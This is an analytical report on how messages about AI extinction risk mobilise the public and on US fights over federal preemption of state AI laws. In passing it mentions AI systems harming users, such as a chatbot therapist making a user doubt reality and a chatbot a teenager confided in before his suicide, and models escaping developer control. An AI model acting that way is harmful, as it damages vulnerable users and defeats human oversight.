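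A mistake may also be irreversible. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, but people might not get a second attempt with an AI system that could stop them from switching it off. Bales (2025), following the philosopher Toby Ord, counts not only extinction but also an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopian dictatorship as existential catastrophes.

Supporters conclude that even a modest probability justifies costly precautions. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean estimate of 16.2 per cent for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million lives, and a law that lowered the chance to 4.5 per cent would save 40 million lives in expectation. *Big Bang, Low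 Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, takes its title from the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Much of the dispute is about the probability, because multiplying even a tiny probability by a large enough loss would justify precautions against any imagined disaster. The researchers' 5 per cent is a judgement, since nobody can observe how often AI causes extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most were about how people use AI now rather than extinction. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent. Precautions that slow AI could also slow medical research.

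To accept the extinction argument, a listener has to draw a conclusion from a probability, whereas most political messages offer an example. She also has to trust forecasts about machines that don't exist yet. She can't check the warning against anything that has happened to her or anyone else, because human extinction has no precedent.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll that July, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons of those who did not. They most often said that other problems were more important. About 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Only 9 per cent said that people would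 keep AI under control, although specialists argue most about whether developers can control what they build.

### Concern and willingness to act

In an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53 per cent of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Few people seem to campaign against AI or stop using it, even though we might expect that from those who believe it will probably kill everyone.

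A message can raise people's concern, their willingness to act or their actual behavior without raising the other two. Concern is how worried people say they are, and willingness to act is what they say they would do about it, such as sign a petition, write to a legislator or join a group. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sees low salience as the problem, since most people already want AI developed more carefully. On that view, a message that only raises concern would achieve little.

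### Social Change Lab's trial in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to measure willingness to act. Its trial of March 2026 involved 3,467 British adults and was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed their plan before they collected the data. The lab used random assignment, had people read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to do something about them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that a technology entrepreneur posted on the online forum LessWrong, summarises the results on an index from 0 to 100:

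| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The essay's author does not explain how the lab built the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the strongest harm was fixed at 100 and the rest were scored against it. An index like that shows the order of the harms but not the size of the effects, so the extinction text's score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of its readers were willing to act. Suppose that zero stands for people who read nothing about AI. If the text on environmental damage made an extra 20 per cent of readers willing to act, the extinction text would have moved about 3 per cent. If the environmental text moved only 5 per cent, the extinction text would have moved fewer than 1 per cent, and all the messages would be weak.

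More than a quarter of the trial's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That makes the trial more convincing than a survey of intentions, although signing takes only a few seconds. But the essay gives only one figure for all participants, so readers can't tell whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about water use. A small difference would also have been hard to detect. The lab planned eight groups in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. If it kept to eight, each had about 430 people. At a signing rate of 25 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 6 percentage points.

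The lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. These findings fit the ranking fairly well. If a data centre is draining a local reservoir, there is a company to be angry with and there are neighbours to protect. Human extinction lies in the future, and there is nobody yet to blame for it. But researchers can't assign anger as they assign texts, so the link between anger and action may arise because people already inclined to protest get angry more easily. Britain's long history of environmental campaigning may also explain the ranking, because people who have signed green petitions before know what to do when they read about environmental damage.

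Job loss scored lower than its place in opinion polls would suggest. A likely reason comes from focus groups in a separate American project, where participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Ranking eighteen messages in America

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran a message test as well as the focus groups. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. In October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

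Respondents did not rate the messages one by one. Each answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages picked at random. The respondent chose the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important. In its simplest version, the score of a message is

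(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

so a message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero. With this many respondents, each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly precise ranking.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by the three about children, which did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but this is slightly overstated, because it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

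The order is probably right for these 18 messages, but it doesn't show whether the lowest-ranked ones work. People had to choose between messages, so some would have come last even if all 18 had moved people to act. The test also had no environmental theme, so it can't confirm the top of the British ranking. Three messages per theme are a small sample of what a good writer might say, and a single message can change a theme's average. The mental-health average was about zero without one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, and lower with it.

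People also predict their own behaviour badly. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate experiment in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. When the researchers ran the messages as advertisements to 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that showed local floods and told people what to do got a better response than the gentle ones. Clicking on an advertisement is a very small act, but it is actual behaviour rather than a prediction.

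The modest score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people are not put off by the size of a catastrophe. That theme did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In an older experiment, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was fictional and set in the future, while the other stories came from news reports. Most extinction messages may therefore be weak because they are abstract, which a campaigner can fix more easily than the subject.

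### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result with three ideas from psychology. The first is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to what they already believe. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which makes it seem far-fetched that AI could go from writing emails to running its own research within a few years. The third is the self-reference effect. People remember and care about information that connects with their own lives, and warnings of an AI takeover describe something nobody has experienced.

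Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI. Mortality avoidance looks the weakest of the three. If people habitually dismissed the thought of their own extinction, half of Americans would be unlikely to tell a pollster that AI will probably cause it. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war, is also evidence against mortality avoidance, because it affected public opinion despite being full of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of European cities. That defends the self-reference effect well, but it leaves little for mortality avoidance to explain.

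Their other evidence also points to personal connection. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 per cent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Internet searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the 2023 statement and then stayed low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the media reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Search data measures little beyond curiosity, but Raine's death evidently raised public interest in regulation more than an international summit on AI safety had.

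It is less clear whether fear of losing control of AI is rising or falling. The LessWrong essay cites Seismic survey figures showing a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing partly on the same survey, describe concern as steady at around 60 per cent. The two findings probably come from different questions, and neither is good enough evidence to claim that warnings have backfired.

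### Whether extinction talk crowds out other harms

Some critics object instead that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and false information. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this idea in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants different accounts of AI and then asked about their concerns. Neuroscience News reports that accounts of future catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about the end of humanity, whichever account they had seen.

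This is good evidence against the view that people have a fixed supply of worry, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts. It doesn't settle the matter for institutions, where one subject can easily displace another because parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, makes this point about the Zurich result and cites other scholars who argue that governance agendas have drawn attention away from documented harms.

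The institutional version of the charge needs separate evidence, however. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of one form of it, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype then distracts people from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not mean less attention to bias. Technology executives who talk about distant dangers while resisting regulation could be a distraction, but that would be more the executives' fault than the argument's.

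The Zurich experiments remove one reason for campaigners to avoid talking about extinction, but because they measured concern rather than willingness to act, they do not give campaigners a reason to bring it up.

### An evening at Harvard

Most message tests give people a sentence or a short text. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard the full argument from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and 89 people completed it both times.

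Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded, choosing from seven bands. The median moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. The jump looks large because the bands are wide. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 respondents stayed in the same band.

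| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if the argument persuades people who have not heard it before. The 20 per cent figure for experts represents two people, too few to conclude that experts become more sceptical.

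The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about the end of humanity, and before it began their median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave without answering the second. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 per cent of participants said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot relied on participants' own accounts of how much their views had changed.

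Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary people can follow the extinction argument and will listen to it. Participants in both studies were not asked to do anything afterwards.

### From "mobilises least" to "should not be said"

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", and the LessWrong essay's author thinks it is the wrong way to build public pressure. The experiments support only the narrower claim that a single short text about extinction makes fewer people willing to act immediately than texts about most of the everyday harms do. For several reasons, this result may not translate into good advice for a campaign.

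Nobody has yet tested what happens when people hear the extinction argument repeatedly over months and talk about it with friends. A British climate project gives some idea of what longer exposure might do. Volunteers screened a 50-minute film about climate and nature and then held a discussion. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of those surveyed within 80 minutes of the start intended to contact a politician, against 74 per cent of those surveyed after more than two hours. The keenest people probably stayed longest, which would explain some of the difference. The organisers also linked the crisis to food prices, energy bills and jobs, so the screenings presented the catastrophe and its everyday effects together rather than setting one against the other.

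Trippenbach and colleagues have a fair answer to this. Famous scientists have been warning the public about AI since 2023, and no mass movement has followed. PauseAI, the largest international group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. The LessWrong essay compares that turnout with the 1,800 signatures on a Pennsylvania petition against one data centre. This exaggerates the gap, because marching takes much more effort than signing.

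If people act on harms that feel close in time, messages about extinction will score badly for as long as it seems remote. That may be changing. According to SmarterArticles, in September 2026, after these experiments, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company publicly put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and the warning made international news. Repeating the British trial would show whether such warnings have made the danger feel closer.

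Average willingness to act can also mislead, because a petition needs many people who care a little, while a new campaign group needs a few who will give up their evenings or their jobs. Suppose one message persuades 30 per cent of its audience to sign a petition and do nothing more, while another turns 1 per cent into full-time activists and leaves the rest unmoved. An index of average willingness would favour the first. The AI-risk community is evidence that a message can have the second effect, since Trippenbach and colleagues remark that early warnings of mortal danger moved its members to act. The right message also depends on the audience. For example, the campaign group ControlAI has won over many British legislators with the extinction argument.

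Who delivers the warning also matters. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes American research in which respondents heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" for AI and stronger export controls on chips, whether or not they feared catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to persuade people about extinction to win support for measures like these.

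The researchers' commitments are a reason for some caution. Social Change Lab told potential funders that it wanted evidence AI safety campaigners could "use immediately", and wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) about what "a future AI safety movement" could learn from its work. Trippenbach and colleagues were testing a strategy they already favoured. But they take the danger of extinction seriously and had no obvious wish for that message to fail, so their sympathies give more reason to doubt the details than the main result. Two other teams, using different methods in different countries, also found that extinction came last.

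### The charge of insincerity

Campaigners who fear extinction but talk to parents about chatbots can be accused of using the parents. Trippenbach and colleagues openly propose that campaigners engage the public on harms people already feel, then turn that energy into rules that also cover existential risks. They hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers.

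Their defence is that the everyday harms are real and nobody has to lie about them. The two kinds of worry also overlap more than the experiments imply. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment above 10 per cent, even if governments and companies take practical steps to reduce it. They said the same of dangerous AI capabilities. "Catastrophic" there means something far short of extinction, but a person can sincerely worry about both.

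The charge is stronger when the two groups' interests diverge. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign about chatbots could end with age limits and parental controls, which would do nothing about a system that escapes human control. Parents might be satisfied with that law and stop campaigning. A campaigner who then told them that the real issue had been extinction would lose their trust, and probably that of the next group. Being open about both worries from the start is safer, and the Zurich experiments suggest that it would not make people care less about immediate harms.

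Advocates who demand drastic measures will also find it hard to avoid talking openly about extinction. Few people would accept that lost jobs or harmful chatbots justify an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, so anyone who asks for a halt will eventually have to argue that AI could cause human extinction.

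## The alliance against federal override of state AI laws

Campaigners who disagree about which danger to talk about have worked together to stop the federal government from overriding state AI laws. By December 2026 Congress had not passed an override, although supporters had tried a budget bill, a defence bill and several standalone bills. The campaigners have yet to agree on a national law of their own.

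### The ten-year ban of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with anything. The clause took up about two pages in a bill of roughly a thousand. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had.

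This was quiet politics in Culpepper's sense, and the clause failed once it drew public attention. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the clause.

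That count makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Cruz himself voted for the amendment once it was clear that the clause would be removed. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so with all 47 Democrats against the ban, four Republicans were enough to remove it. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht suggests in *The Devil You Know* that the technology investors and executives close to the White House had stopped fighting for the ban by the time of the vote, because they could see they would lose a debate the public was following.

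### A defence bill and an executive order

By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt at an override, this time in the defence bill that Congress passes every year (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). A legislator who disliked the override might have had to vote against soldiers' pay to stop it. Negotiators left the override out. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

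Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order's two main provisions told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) judged from an early draft of the order that this approach would have far less force than legislation.

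Pressure can work without a legal victory, though. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has opposed every override attempt since the order, complained that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. Elsewhere the order seems to have deterred few legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly defying Trump's warnings.

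In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed another way to override state AI laws. Under its proposed policy statement, existing federal rules would already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By the end of November, no court had settled the matter.

### Offers of a national law in exchange

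In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Democrats dismissed the bill that followed as a partisan manoeuvre, and it stalled, according to Tech and Business' *White House AI preemption bill stalls as Democrats reject partisan push*.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more substantial offer by publishing a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. LawAI, a legal research group, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's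 Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

The draft defined "development" broadly, as anything a developer does or directs before it deploys a model, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A state therefore could not have required a safety test before release, though it could presumably still have regulated how employers use a finished model to choose between job applicants. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

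In July Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for people and firms that use AI, and protections for minors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no action since.

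| Proposal | State laws it would block | What it would put in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Budget clause, 2025 | Most laws on AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of the leading developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports | National rules on those subjects, with licensed evaluators |
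| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Laws on the same subjects, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Evaluators who certify themselves, and federal court orders in extreme cases |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | A national minimum |

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company had opposed the ten-year ban. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that states pass narrow disclosure rules to apply until Congress set a national standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic is a large donor to Public First, whose co-founder Brad Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the groups that fought hardest against override. Many people in the AI-risk community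 had therefore counted on the company as an ally.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check developers' models for catastrophic risks and report any imminent danger within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

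Critics objected mainly to the draft's limits on blocking dangerous models, rather than to override on its own. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the draft treats most state laws much as the FRONTIER Act does and leaves child-safety laws alone. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, concluded that it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is today. The court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but the text does not mention the harm of leaving the model on the market.

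The draft would also have required a new act of Congress to tighten the rules, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer do so themselves. But Hashim found some of its provisions better than FRONTIER's, including those on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the override wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language because congressional offices asked for a text, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill but objects that a company's opening request sets the limit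 for what Congress will consider. The objection seems fair, because legislators seldom pass a stricter law than the best-known safety-minded company has asked for.

### After the November election

Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). From January they can keep any override off the floor of either chamber. But they can't easily pass a strict national law, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate and Trump can veto whatever passes. To defeat a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, sees the veto threat as a chance for light rules that address the main concerns.

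Trahan has since changed her terms. On 19 November she published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protects people more than the federal one. Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require more frequent audits but let companies choose a friendlier auditor, and a developer could spend years challenging that law in court.

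### The case for one national rulebook

The argument for override begins with how companies sell AI. A developer trains one model and offers it to the whole country over the internet. It can't sensibly build a separate version for each state, so in practice the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. California has about an eighth of the American population, and people in other states can't vote for its legislators. If AI affects the whole nation's economy and security, Congress is the legislature that represents everyone who has to live with the rules.

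State rules also differ in ways that cost money. DLA Piper compares three state laws on the most advanced models, and only the Illinois law requires outside audits. A Massachusetts proposal would require outside evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If each state's paperwork cost a company $200,000 a year, complying in twenty states would cost $4 million. Google would hardly notice that expense, but it could put a firm with $5 million in revenue out of business. Large companies can therefore tolerate a patchwork of state laws that keeps smaller rivals out.

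Many people who worry about AI catastrophe accept part of the case for federal override. An escaped model could cause harm across state lines, and only the federal government can draw on intelligence agencies and classified weapons research. Even as it endorsed a California safety law, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the federal government was best placed to handle the safety of the most advanced models.

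Defenders of state laws reply that all this supports passing a national law, not cancelling state laws before there is one. In Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025), Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of those laws, called the 2025 campaign "a push to ban states from doing anything". State legislators have also worked together to keep their bills fairly similar, and the laws on advanced models mostly exempt small firms. A company that faces several state laws also has a reason to negotiate a federal safety law, and it loses its best reason to help pass one once it has an override. This reply is convincing against the ten-year ban but much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state duties it blocks with national ones.

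### Who joined, and why

Child-safety groups joined the alliance because states were passing rules on chatbots while Congress was not, and because state attorneys general can sue companies that harm children. Later drafts of the override addressed much of this concern by exempting laws that protect minors. The White House went further and tried to pair child protection with override, and Feedbagel's *Big Tech's last-ditch push for federal AI preemption before midterm elections* compares this pairing to a shotgun wedding. If such offers improve, these groups may have less reason to stay in the alliance.

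Unions have more influence in some state capitals than in Washington, so they would lose influence if a federal law moved decisions about workplace AI to Congress. Opponents of data centres similarly worried about losing local control. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues for state and local authority in *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*.

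State officials were defending their own authority. In 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the ten-year ban, as did 17 Republican governors. In a later letter opposing the defence-bill attempt, the California Attorney General called the states laboratories of democracy that can respond quickly to new technology. A Republican governor in Arkansas can agree with that and still dislike all of California's AI laws. Kristen Gonzalez, a Democratic state senator in New York, told Pluribus News that states now had a mandate to use the power they had protected, and that their laws could become models for a federal one.

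Populist conservatives distrust large technology companies and suspect them of using Trump. Joe Allen, an ally of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, warned that handing control of AI to the companies and "an ineffective Congress" would be a disaster for the president. This group mattered a lot in 2025 because the alliance could not have removed the budget clause without Republican votes. Leicht argues that the technology executives around Trump have money and expertise but no bloc of voters behind them, so they do best on subjects that other Republicans don't care about, and other Republicans were starting to care about AI.

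For AI-risk groups, state legislatures were the only ones passing safety laws for the most advanced models. Carson objected that the June draft turned the existing floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. By then ARI, which was founded to promote AI safety, was also making its allies' arguments. Its statement mentions artists, civil rights and children online, and it ran its campaign with Public Citizen and other organisations.

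### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Imagine a parents' group, a union and an AI-risk group that all oppose override. The parents most want national limits on chatbots for children, the union wants notice before companies replace workers with AI, and the AI-risk group wants tests of powerful models. The industry's allies in the Senate will accept one of these if they get override in return. The three groups rank the results like this, with 1 as the best:

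| Result | Parents | Union | AI-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws stay as they are | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Override plus chatbot limits | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Override plus layoff notice | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Override plus model tests | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Override alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three prefer the present situation to federal override alone. For each of the deals, two of the three also prefer the present situation, so no deal can unite them.

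Now suppose that 46 senators side with the industry and that each group can sway 18 of the remaining 54. A bill needs 60 votes to pass, so 41 senators can block one. The groups' 54 senators are enough to block a bill that contains only the override. But a bill with all three of the groups' demands and no override would get only those 54 votes, so it would fail too.

The industry can still reach 60 votes by making a deal with one member of the alliance. If the parents accept their deal, their 18 votes and the industry's 46 make 64, and the bill passes over the objections of the other two groups. A deal with either the union or the AI-risk group would have the same result. The alliance lasts only as long as every member refuses an offer it would prefer to the present situation, perhaps because it doubts the offer or expects to need its allies again. This example is simplified, since real senators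 do not belong to pressure groups and real bills can partly meet several demands. Trahan's floor would address some of each group's concerns, but it gives the industry so little that its 46 supporters might not vote for it.

### Leicht's case for a deal

Leicht has urged AI-risk groups to make such a deal since 2025, when he backed a proposal by Dean Ball, the regulation sceptic who helped write the joint poll on California's SB 1047. The industry would get its single rulebook in return for accepting federal safety rules for the most advanced models.

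The reception of the June draft confirmed Leicht's fears. He writes in *The Flood* that the draft would have applied the strongest state safety rules nationally, made them easier to enforce and funded the government's AI testing centre. ARI responded with advertisements against Trahan that linked override to civil rights violations and school shootings and did not discuss the safety rules. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doubts that the draft could have passed anyway. He worries more about the lesson that the next politician who takes AI risk seriously but disagrees with the alliance about privacy or copyright will draw from what happened to Trahan.

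Leicht traces the response to the alliance itself. It stretches from Democratic convention delegates to readers of the right-wing site Breitbart, and it mobilises people against the industry very well. But most of its members care little about narrow rules for advanced models and would never trade state powers for them. The alliance can therefore delay a bill but can't negotiate one, and AI-risk groups that depend on it can't easily negotiate either. He wants more organisations with different politics and different donors, so that some can talk to Republicans and others to the labour left.

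The alliance's supporters have two good answers. First, they expected that waiting would bring better terms, and so far it has. In June the proposed override covered every state law on AI development. In July it covered three subjects, and Trahan's November outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The election probably did more than the campaign to bring about that last change, but a deal in June would have given up state powers that a deal now would not have to. Second, AI is still regulated during the delay, because state laws stay in force and legislators keep adding to them.

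They also answer that Democrats will write the next technology laws, and few Democrats can risk defying unions and child-safety groups. Leicht takes this argument seriously, and the election has strengthened it. He replies that any law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so someone has to make the case to Republicans in terms they accept. That remains true in the new Congress, since a Republican president holds the veto.

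Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will become dangerous. A union loses little if a national law passes in 2029 instead of 2027, as long as states stay free to act. Someone who expects AI to improve itself without human help next year, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks is possible, may prefer a weak law now to a strong one later. But a weak law might prevent a stronger one, which is Hashim's objection to the Anthropic draft.

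### The case for a broad movement

Other members of the AI-risk community want to go well beyond a defensive alliance. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field spent years on private meetings and long blog posts and left the public to lobbyists and populists. Excessive insularity was one of the mistakes named most often in a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts. Women are more than twice as worried about AI as men, yet few work in the field. The essay recommends that AI-risk groups support people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres, and start from those concerns when explaining how the same companies could lose control of what they build.

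Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI-risk groups will never match the industry's money, so they need allies who can bring voters and protesters. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the AI-risk community debates strategy, called for organising in unions and churches. Their members already trust one another and turn up to meetings, which a new campaign would take years to achieve. This organising is starting small. For example, a coalition in Pittsburgh has two union members.

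Leicht fears an "omnicause", a movement that takes up everyone's complaints and ends with a law that leaves out catastrophic risk. He thinks the AI-risk community's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could waste both. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not these experts approve, and that organised constituencies will decide what the law contains. Both could be right, since a group with no allies may have its demand ignored, while one with many may see its demand traded away first. Coalition members would reduce the second danger by agreeing in writing, before a bill appears, on a few shared clauses that none of them may give up.

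### Would a second cause make AI safety partisan?

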